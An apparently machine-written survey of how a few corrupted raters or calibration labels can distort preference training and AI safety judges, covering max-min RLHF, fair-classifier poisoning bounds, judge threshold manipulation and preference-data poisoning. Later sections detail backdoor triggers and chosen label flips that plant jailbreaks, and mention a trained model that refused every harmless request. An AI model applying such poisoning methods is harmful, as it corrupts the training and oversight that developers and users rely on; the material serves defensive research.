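Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, draws settings from a distribution that shifts towards the badly served ones but stays spread over a neighbourhood. They chose this to keep training stable, because the pure minimum would credit improvement only at the single worst setting and would jump whenever a different setting became the worst. This smoothing should also limit the influence of a tiny corrupted region, since neighbouring settings always keep some of the weight.

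Giving an objective more weight can expose honest errors in its reward model. In their experiments, one harmlessness reward model gave high scores to refusals even when the question was about the health benefits of yogurt. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models trained with every method they compared refused such questions.

### Between the average and the minimum

A developer can also choose something between the average and the minimum. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare-weighted objective of this kind to decide whom to ask for ratings. In their setting, an AI model predicts most of each person's preferences from a profile, and the budget covers human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons. Let U_i be a score for how accurately the training labels represent person i. The objective is the sum over all people of

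w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

where w_i is a fixed priority for the person and ρ controls the concern for whoever is badly represented. With ρ at 1 and equal priorities, this amounts to maximizing the average. As ρ falls below 1, improvements for poorly represented people count for more, and Ding and colleagues prove that a sufficiently negative ρ leads to the max-min choice, provided that choice is unique.

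The value of a small improvement for person i is proportional to w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1), where w_i is the person's priority and U_i is their score. In one of the paper's main settings, ρ is −5 and members of a target group have double priority. A small improvement for someone with a score of 0.5 then counts 7.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9, or 15 times as much if only the first person is in the target group.

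The algorithm uses AI predictions made beforehand to choose all its questions, so raters cannot get more questions by giving strange answers. However, it treats every human label it collects as correct. A dishonest rater who used a misleading profile to join the target group could receive more questions than most people, and nothing in the objective would discount their answers.

### Small groups are noisy even when honest

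The minority's reward model can be inaccurate even if no one corrupts it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority poorly when the group supplies few annotations, even if all of them are honest. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the annotations before its results came close to the majority's.

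In the next experiment, the minority mostly preferred positive reviews but also partly preferred short ones, and its share of the data varied. Its average score under MaxMin-RLHF was 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the annotations, 0.63 at 5% and 0.59 at 1%. Training on the group's true preferences would have given 0.81. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted guiding questions and the majority wanted brief answers, the score fell from 0.30 at a 20% share to 0.14 at 5%, but rose to 0.24 at 1%.

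The cause is sampling error. The bound on the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that group. Cutting a group's share of a fixed dataset from 20% to 1% makes the main part of that bound about 4.5 times as large. The max-min objective then trains the whole language model on the developer's least reliable reward model.

More labels from the same mix of raters would reduce this random error but not the local contamination. With few labels, the developer may not be able to tell the two apart.

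Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning features of good answers from everyone's ratings and using each group's own ratings only to decide how much each feature matters to that group. This raised the minority's film-review score at a 1% share from 0.59 to 0.69, and its mathematics score at 5% from 0.14 to 0.29. The original method did slightly better on the mathematics task at shares of 15% and 20%. The new method might also weaken an attack, because a few false minority labels would have little influence on features learned from the whole dataset, though they could still change how much each feature appears to matter to the group. We can't tell from this study whether it would, because the simulated raters always chose the response with the higher true score.

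### A limit that more data cannot remove

Researchers in fair classification faced a similar problem before max-min training was applied to language models. They study programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and must treat two groups of people comparably. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked how much unfairness an attacker can force on any learning method.

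One of their measures is demographic parity, which requires both groups to receive a "yes" at the same rate. The unfairness of a decision rule is the difference between the two rates. Each training example falls under the attacker's control with probability α, and the attacker may replace it with anything, including a false statement of which group the person belongs to. If P0 and P1 are the two groups' shares of the population, there are learning problems on which the attacker can, with probability at least one half, force excess unfairness of at least

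α / (2 × P0 × P1 × (1 − α)), capped at 1

Excess unfairness is the unfairness beyond that of the best available rule. With α at 1%, the bound is about 2 percentage points when the groups are of equal size, about 10.6 points when the minority is 5% of the population, and about 51 points when it is 1%. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples.

The proof constructs two worlds that no learner can tell apart. For example, suppose 5% of loan applicants belong to a minority and α is 1%. Nearly all applicants are either majority applicants who deserve a loan or minority applicants who don't. Two rare types, X and Y, each make up about 0.5% of the population. In the first world, type X are minority applicants who deserve a loan and type Y are majority applicants who don't. In the second world, X and Y are swapped. The learner chooses between two rules. Both accept the common majority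 type and reject the common minority type, but one also accepts X and the other also accepts Y.

In either world, the attacker fills the corrupted 1% with examples of X and Y as they would look in the other world. For both X and Y, each version then makes up 0.5% of the dataset, so the dataset looks the same whichever world produced it. A learner can do no better than guess, and more data doesn't help because the two versions remain equally common. If the learner guesses wrong, it rejects the deserving minority applicants and accepts the undeserving majority ones.

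The example is deliberately extreme. Even the better rule accepts only about 10% of the minority and 99% of the majority, while the worse one accepts none of the minority and all of the majority. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but real ones may be much easier. Some are trivially safe, because a rule that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair whatever an attacker does. But Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learning methods that, given enough data, come within a constant factor of the bound on every problem. Dividing by the minority's share is therefore a real feature of the worst case, not the result of a loose proof.

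Their second theorem matters more to anyone who relies on accuracy tests, because those tests would miss the unfairness it describes. On some problems, the attacker can force the learner to choose a rule that is as accurate as any available but has excess unfairness of at least α/(2 × P0), again capped at 1. For the 5% minority, that lower bound is 10 points.

### Randomised decisions as a partial answer

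Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reply that the learner can do better if it may randomise. Their learner starts from an ordinary rule but ignores it in a fraction of cases and tosses a weighted coin instead. The fraction and the coin's weighting can differ between groups.

They first calculate how far an attacker can distort a group's apparent rate of "yes" decisions. If the group's true share is r, the distortion is at most

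α / [(1 − α) × r + α]

This is also the corrupted share of a group's data when the attacker puts every corrupted example into that group. With α at 1%, the share is about 2% for a group that makes up half the population and 16.8% for a 5% minority. A fair rule may therefore look unfair by nearly 17 percentage points. To make the rates match again, the learner can randomise about 17% of its decisions about the minority, which is less than 1% of all its decisions.

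For demographic parity, this keeps the loss of accuracy roughly proportional to α, which is as good as a learner can do without a fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, which compares the groups' acceptance rates only among people who deserve a "yes", the loss can grow with the square root of α, so an α of 1% can mean a loss on the order of 10%. Blum and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the square root.

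Randomising helps other fairness rules much less. Equalized odds requires groups to have equal error rates among the deserving and among the undeserving. Under this rule, an attacker can force a large loss of accuracy on some natural data distributions, and the loss does not shrink along with α. The same is true of minimax error, which judges a classifier by its worst-served group. Of the rules studied, minimax error is the closest to the max-min objective, and it falls in the most vulnerable class.

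The reply also covers only accuracy. Blum and colleagues require the learner's decisions to look fair on the corrupted data. By their formula, two groups with equal rates on that data could still differ by up to about 18 percentage points on honest data when the minority is 5%. Randomising keeps the decisions accurate overall, but it does not guarantee that the minority gets the treatment the fairness rule requires.

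### Poisoning a fairness constraint

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested the idea on COMPAS, a standard dataset about criminal defendants. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with and without requiring equalized odds between Black and white defendants. The attacker added examples equal to 10% of the clean training data. In the milder attack, these were all genuine records with their original labels, and the attacker only chose which to include. In the stronger attack, the attacker could also flip labels.

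The table shows the fairness gap on clean test data, averaged over 100 runs. The gap is the larger of the two differences in error rate between the groups.

| Added training data | No fairness constraint | Gap limited to 0.1 in training | Gap limited to 0.01 in training | Exact equality in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random genuine records | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
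| Genuine records chosen by the attacker | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Records chosen by the attacker, who could also flip labels | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

On clean data, the constraint worked. Limiting the gap to 0.01 in training brought it down to 0.06 in the test, against 0.21 without a constraint. Under the milder attack, the same constraint produced a gap of 0.37, which is worse than the 0.26 of an unconstrained model under attack. The tighter the constraint, the larger the gap the attacker could cause. (Chang and colleagues used the most effective of their attacks for each kind of model, and a different training method for exact equality.)

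The attack put most of its records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. A classifier without a constraint didn't have to fit those records, and it got nearly all of them wrong. The constrained classifier had to balance error rates across groups, so it fitted about a fifth of them, which made it less accurate on everyone else. White defendants, who made up 61% of the training data, had the larger loss of accuracy.

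The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the clean training data and the learning method, and could also use the hardest cases, which Chang and colleagues had removed from the clean data and the test data because such cases make an attack's effect difficult to see. Hard cases alone do not explain the result, however, because adding randomly chosen ones raised the gap for the 0.01 constraint only to 0.13.

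### From classifiers to language models

Whether a developer is training a loan classifier or a reward model, 1% of the dataset can be a sixth of a 5% minority's data, and a method that fits the minority separately will learn from that sixth. The way the COMPAS attack worked probably also applies in part to reward models, because a protected objective forces training to fit examples that it could otherwise neglect.

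The size of the damage does not carry over to language models. Konstantinov and Lampert's bound concerns the difference between two rates of "yes" decisions, while max-min training raises the lowest reward and allows the groups to remain unequal. Logistic regression has few parameters, so fitting false records about one group readily worsens its decisions about another. A language model can behave differently from prompt to prompt, which might confine the damage to the topics of the false labels. That would spare the majority, but the minority would still get a model trained on preferences that aren't its own. It is also unclear how Blum and colleagues' remedy would apply to a language model. The model already picks its words partly at random, but writing an essay has no obvious equivalent of choosing randomly between "yes" and "no".

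Researchers do not yet know whether a few dishonest raters can turn a language model's minority protection against the people it protects, or against everyone else. The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues simulated honest raters. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list protection of minorities and robustness to manipulation as separate goals for a method of combining ratings. They suggest that rules which minimize the largest regret may be harder to manipulate than the averaging in ordinary RLHF. That is plausible for an attacker in the majority, whose labels lose weight when the worst-off group determines the outcome. But the labels of an attacker inside the protected group gain weight, which would tend to make manipulation easier.

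To test this directly, researchers would put the same number of false labels either in the minority's data or evenly across all the data, and train on each version with both pooled and max-min objectives. They would then score the resulting models against each group's honest preferences rather than with the reward models, which would have learned from the false labels. They would also have to vary the minority's size, because at a 1% share the sampling error that Mukherjee and colleagues measured with honest labels could hide much of the effect. Any defence would have to avoid removing the minority's sincere ratings along with the false ones.

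## When AI judges multiply a few experts' labels

In the methods described so far, people labelled the training examples. Developers now often have an AI judge do this, and ask people only to write its rules and label a small set of examples used to tune and check it. In an ordinary training set, honest raters' labels help counteract a false one, but a false label in this small set can change how the judge labels everything else.

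Developers have good reasons for the change, since human labels are expensive and go out of date when a safety policy changes. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for training a model directly from a written policy, is designed for the common case where an organisation has a usage guideline or a regulation but no labelled examples.

### One pipeline, step by step

OpenAI documented an early pipeline of this kind in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The chat models it was used to train are long out of date, but later systems have kept many of its parts.

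The pipeline begins with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. The model should refuse briefly when asked for help with a crime, decline with empathy when asked for methods of suicide, and comply when asked to summarise a news article about a crime. Mu and colleagues took both documents as given.

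They broke the policies into short yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response criticizes the user." A language model judges a response against one statement at a time, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a score. Rules then rank the combinations of statements. When the model being trained should refuse, a short and polite refusal is best, a judgmental one is worse, and compliance is unacceptable.

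The researchers labelled 518 machine-written responses by hand, marking which statements were true of each. Of these, 268 were "comply" responses, 132 were brief refusals and 118 were gentle refusals. The researchers then ran the judge on this set, looked at its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, usually several times. The largest judge averaged 93.6% accuracy and the smallest 43.8%.

The rest of the training data needed no human labels. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of deliberately different quality, and the judge and other automatic filters confirmed that each had the intended virtues or faults. An algorithm used the rankings to choose a weight for each of the judge's scores. During training, the reward for a response to a safety prompt was

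total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the φs are the judge's scores and the ws are their weights. The weights came from about 26,800 machine-written responses, or 52 for every response that a person had labelled.

The 518 labels also set the pass mark for the main internal test, because Mu and colleagues turned the judge's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts using the cut-offs that worked best on the labelled responses. A mistake in those labels could therefore have distorted the training and the test in the same direction. The researchers recognised that errors might be correlated and added other tests, including one in which team members judged responses without knowing which model had written them.

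In that blind test, the model trained with the judge avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and unnecessary refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on ordinary human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. The team also trained a reward model on only 518 human-rated responses, and the result was slightly worse on both measures than either alternative. The same number of labels evidently produced better results when people used them to tune a judge.

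More recent judges take the policy as input, so OpenAI can now change a policy without retraining the judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with older classifiers, which learned from thousands of labelled examples and were never given the policy behind them. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, and tested the public version against a "golden set" of trusted labels. The announcement does not give the number of experts or labels.

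In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI judge called Jev instead of a trained reward model. Jev returns the probability p that a response is harmful, and they used 1 − p as the reward on harmful prompts. When they also rewarded helpfulness on other prompts, the success rate of attacks on a small Llama model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

### Where people's choices enter

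A single person can have a large effect by changing the wording of the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of a judge's prompt and found that wording alone could shift the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, argue that a trustworthy judge should give the same verdict under two policies that mean the same thing. By their measure, some judges were about ten times as reliable as others, but ordinary accuracy rankings did not show this difference.

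The choice of examples can matter even if every label is correct. For their comparison model, Mu and colleagues asked experienced raters to collect and score four responses to each safety prompt. Only a third of the harmless prompts had an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team had not intended this and fixed it by adding a refusal to the examples for every harmless prompt.

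Researchers often supply the calibration labels themselves, and may supply very few. The judge that Kumar and colleagues ran on PKU-SafeRLHF also cleaned their training data and scored every model they trained. Two of the researchers checked it on 200 responses. Its verdicts matched theirs on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed a response they considered unsafe. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where AI judges supplied both the reward and the final scores, three researchers validated the scoring judge on 150 responses.

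A judge can score any number of examples at almost no cost. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the small human-labelled set, which the developer uses to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction. If some of those labels are false, the developer will correct for the wrong error rate, and running the judge on more examples will not reveal the problem.

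### How three labels can change 60,000

A few calibration labels can have the most influence when they set the threshold for calling a response harmful. Suppose a developer wants to label 1,000,000 responses as safe or harmful. An AI judge gives each a harm score between 0 and 1, and responses that score above the threshold count as harmful. To set the threshold, experts label 200 responses and mark 40 as harmful. The developer picks the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of those 40, so it can miss up to two.

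The five lowest scores among the 40 are 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.42 misses the first two and catches the other 38, so the developer sets it there.

Suppose one expert falsely marks the three lowest-scoring of these responses as safe. Only 37 responses labeled harmful remain, and the threshold is allowed to miss only one of them. The threshold rises to 0.61. If 6% of the million responses score between 0.42 and 0.61, 60,000 labels change from harmful to safe. Falsely marking safe responses as harmful can change as many labels or more. For the last row of the table, suppose the expert marks three safe responses, with scores of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, as harmful, and 15% of the million score between 0.18 and 0.42.

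| Calibration labels | Number marked harmful | Threshold | Effect on the million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 40 | 0.42 | None |
| Three harmful responses marked safe | 37 | 0.61 | 60,000 change from harmful to safe |
| Three safe responses marked harmful | 43 | 0.18 | 150,000 change from safe to harmful |

The relabelled responses also have no honest raters to offset the wrong labels. In the earlier fraud example, eight honest raters offset much of what the two colluders did, but here the judge gives every response in the affected range the same wrong label. A cost model trained on those labels would learn to treat that range as clearly safe.

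A larger calibration set makes the threshold much less sensitive to a few false labels. With 2,000 labels, 400 of them "harmful", the same three false labels would move the threshold from the 21st-lowest harmful score to the 23rd-lowest, and those two scores would usually be almost identical.

The thresholds in real projects can be just as sensitive. Lee, Moon and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high enough, and in some of their training runs they sent less confident cases to a stronger judge. They set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest confidence threshold at which Jev was at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. When a new version of Jev came out, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two examples. They kept 0.93, which still met the accuracy requirement. A team that recalibrated automatically would have accepted more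 verdicts without checking them.

A judge also multiplies its own mistakes. On one test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Adding a second judge gives less protection than one might expect, because two public safety classifiers each missed about half of those 30. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three. The form of the reward also mattered. The amount of harmful output that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs that used its probability as the reward, but rose in both runs that used an all-or-nothing reward with a 50% threshold.

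### Small panels with a wide reach

The expert and public panels that advise AI companies are useful examples because their sizes are public and a few people's judgements reach very large numbers of users. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated these panels.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in the company's network wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

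OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, which it used to train and evaluate the model. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because ChatGPT has so many users, any error in the guides would affect many people at a dangerous moment.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, drew on 262 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the part of the data that compares the AI grader with physicians. In that part, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements against 34 shared criteria, typically with two physicians on each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own figures, agreement between physicians was 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and the AI grader was in about the same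 range.

Researchers have also used the criteria from physicians working with OpenAI to grade a competitor's product. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of these criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader and leaving HealthBench's grading instructions unchanged.

OpenAI has also asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and twenty prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. An AI ranker applied the Model Spec to the same responses and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI selected the prompts, and its internal reviewers decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The company acknowledges that these choices shaped the feedback, that participants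 all had to read English, and that a heavily automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria that participants in that exercise had rated or written across 986 prompts. Participants could add their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated only by the person who wrote it therefore counts half as much as one with the same average rating from sixteen people. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, favouring those with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues present the data as a tool for studying disagreement and warn that the shorter version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

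### A few experts or many raters

The strongest reason to use a few experts is that ordinary raters can make honest mistakes about important things. Some raters in Mu and colleagues' experiments preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Adding more raters with the same preference would have made the mistake look like a consensus instead of correcting it.

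A small panel is also easier to vet. A developer can confirm that ten named psychiatrists are licensed and ask any of them to explain a label, which isn't practical with thousands of anonymous accounts. Experts can be consistent if the task is narrow enough. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, trained clinicians agreed with one another at a chance-corrected score of 0.77, and AI judges agreed with the clinicians at least as closely. Its developers attribute this agreement to a rubric with narrower questions, arranged as a flow chart.

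HealthBench is also reassuring, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in its verdicts. Few physicians were therefore consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. These results don't rule out a physician who answered dishonestly on only one criterion, because that would barely change the physician's overall average.

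The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) agreed much less. They rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention disorders.

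The psychiatrists disagreed because they held different views of good care, which each applied consistently. One gave a high score for "boundaries" only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. A colleague scored the same responses between 3 and 5. Even with honest raters, the choice of whom to hire could have changed the limit greatly. With a pass mark of 3, a developer who hired only the stricter psychiatrist would have failed at least 92% of the responses, while one who hired only the more lenient colleague would have passed nearly all of them.

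The gap between 0.77 and 0.295 probably has more to do with the questions than with the clinicians. A rater's professional philosophy has less influence on the answer to "Did the response do this specific thing?" than on the answer to "How good was it, from 1 to 5?" A narrow rubric still reflects the philosophy of the people who write it, who may be an even smaller group than the people who label. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with symptoms of psychosis, clinicians helped to write the criteria, and raters without clinical expertise then applied them with substantial agreement.

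A few well-vetted experts seem the better choice when a policy has already settled what counts as harmful and the remaining difficulty is technical. But if experts disagree about what the limit should be, the labels from a panel of three depend mostly on who was invited.

### Whether a readable policy exposes tampering

A written policy gives reviewers a standard for checking a suspicious label, which thousands of other labels do not provide. A second person can apply the same rule to the same response, and a label that contradicts the rule is an error whatever the rater's motive. Changes to the policy are also easy to track, and a new sentence permitting some kind of fraud would be hard to miss. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues for explicit rules as a public reference point that people can criticise.

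Reading a rubric reveals the limit a judge enforces only if the judge follows the rubric, which it may not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria while leaving the responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may be due to errors in them.

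Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that natural-looking changes to a judge's rubric could pass the usual benchmark checks, yet lower the judge's accuracy on other harm judgements by up to 27.9% and shift the behaviour of models trained on its verdicts. A reviewer who only reads the rubric would probably approve such a change.

The published material may also be incomplete. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, publishes its labels and broad categories but not its internal policy definitions, so outsiders can recompute its scores but cannot check the labels against the full rules. Other developers publish a policy but keep the calibration labels and thresholds private. A change like the one from 0.42 to 0.61 would then not appear in anything the public can read.

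A written policy therefore makes crude tampering much easier to spot, but gives less protection against a careful insider. The small size of the calibration set may be a more useful safeguard, because a second group can relabel all of it. At 57 seconds an item, the pace of the students who labelled AIMS, one person could label 518 responses in about eight hours, though judging several yes-or-no statements per response would take longer. The 265,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF would take about 4,200 hours at the same pace. A second group using the same rubric could find false labels but not a slanted rubric. Some of its members would have to judge the responses from the original policy, without seeing the rubric, to detect the slant.

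## What experiments with poisoned preference data found

Since 2023, researchers have poisoned preference data to test whether false labels change the trained language model. The share of the data they had to corrupt ranges from 0.5% to 50%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they were trying to change.

Some experiments plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever a prompt contains it but behave normally otherwise. Others cause a general shift, such as longer or more harmful answers on every subject. A corrupted subgroup of raters would more likely cause a shift in one category, such as fraud. Researchers have studied this kind of shift least.

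The three kinds of change differ in how many honest labels the attacker must overcome. No honest rater has judged prompts that contain a secret phrase, so the attacker supplies every label on how to answer them, and local contamination is 100% however small the attacker's share of the dataset. To make a model more harmful in general, the attacker has to overcome all the honest harmlessness labels, while a shift in one category mainly requires overcoming the honest labels in that category.

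### The first experiments

*RLHFPoison* (2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that makes a model's answers generally longer by swapping the winner and loser in some comparisons. The experiments used the training code from *Safe RLHF* and only the harmlessness comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* later measured the effect on several models by applying RankPoison to 5% of the comparisons in two datasets. Answers became 25% to 44% longer after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and 55% to 163% longer after training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

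In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attacker who added a secret trigger phrase to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get harmful answers on any subject. The reward model was easy to poison, but the attack didn't carry over to the language model trained with it until the attacker controlled about 4% of the data. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack.

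*Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of altering existing ones. Additions equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset made a model mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. This narrow change in content did not involve the model's safety limits. Using a smaller reward model, with 770 million parameters instead of 3 billion, gave no useful protection.

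PoisonBench, a set of tests that Fu, Sharma and colleagues published in 2024, covered a wider range of models and attacks. The poison's effect and its share of the data had a roughly straight-line relationship when one of the two was plotted on a logarithmic scale.

### Why chosen flips do more than random ones

These early results suggested that planting a trigger typically requires poisoning 4% or 5% of the data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did it with about 0.5%. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model, using 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. Their attacker first trained a copy of the model on honest data and used it to estimate which comparisons would influence training most.

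The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers to prompts containing the trigger were, on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Random comparisons | Chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, did as much damage by this measure as poisoning about 1,700 at random. By a second measure, based on a reward model trained on honest data, the 1,700 random ones did somewhat more damage.

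The attack was far harder without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, flipping labels that the attacker selected had less effect without a trigger than flipping random labels had with one. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip a selected 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping a random 50%. That effect is severe, because flipping a random half of the labels leaves them with no information about what raters preferred.

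Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between random and chosen flips. Suppose honest raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a share α of all labels flips at random. The new probability p′ satisfies

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2α) × (p − ½)

Random flips shrink the majority's lead but cannot reverse it until they reach half of the labels. If 5% of the labels flip at random, a 70% preference for A becomes 68%. If an attacker puts the same number of flips into a tenth of the comparisons, always from A to B, half the labels there change and A's share of them falls from 70% to 20%. Random flips can still plant a trigger, probably because the false labels all concern prompts with the same phrase and are therefore concentrated in a similar way.

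*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from May 2026, adds a geometric reason. It analyses DPO for a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on a list of features of each response. At each training step, every comparison pushes the model's parameters, and the parameters move according to the sum of the pushes. Flipping a comparison's label changes its push by β times the difference between the two responses' features, where β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. This change is the same at every stage of training, so K flips change the total push by the sum of K fixed amounts.

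If the largest of these changes has length B, and μ is the greatest similarity between any two of them (0 for changes at right angles, 1 for parallel ones), the total change is at most

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

For 212 flips, the limit is about 15 times B when μ is 0 and 212 times B when μ is 1. Flips that push in unrelated directions therefore have little combined effect. Flipping the label on a pair of nearly identical responses also has little effect, because their features are almost the same.

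The experiments in that paper were very small, with 7 false labels among 50 comparisons or 10 among 401. The researchers made each target by flipping labels, so they already knew that those flips would reach it. In the smaller test, the attack found all seven false labels, and the retrained model was about 19 times as far from the honest model as from the attacker's target.

A developer can make the same calculation, because flipping a label has the same size of effect whichever response the label favours. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* to remove or discount the comparisons that could do the most damage, without trying to identify the false labels.

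When a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, such as 100,000 comparisons and a few thousand features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. An attacker can therefore look for the set that needs the fewest flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* applied this method to the flips that RankPoison had selected. On the 160,800 comparisons of HH-RLHF, it needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, although the answers also lengthened less. On 73,907 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, it needed 8% to 13% fewer, and the answers lengthened about as much as before or more. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, it did not reduce the number of flips. A small dataset that defines a safety constraint would have less of this redundancy for an attacker to exploit, although each label in it has more influence.

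A test that uses only randomly chosen poisoned examples can seriously understate the risk. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in Llama 3 8B by adding false example answers, a different kind of data from comparisons. With the number of false examples fixed, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which ones they used. Ranking examples one at a time did poorly at finding the strongest set, because two individually powerful examples may add little to each other's effect. Their search method needed a few hundred training runs.

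Few raters could choose so carefully. They see only the items assigned to them, and they may not know which model the developer will train. This matters because the most influential comparisons can differ greatly between models. Pathmanathan and colleagues identified the most influential 0.5% of comparisons for each of three models and found that Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of them, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A data supplier or a training platform is much better placed to select the labels it changes. But raters who all work on one category get some of the benefit without selecting anything, because their assignments concentrate their labels on one subject.

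### Why a reward model can get in the way

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with training through a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned from 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. It then learned from HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons by one of the two methods. The poisoned items were selected at random, and all contained the same trigger.

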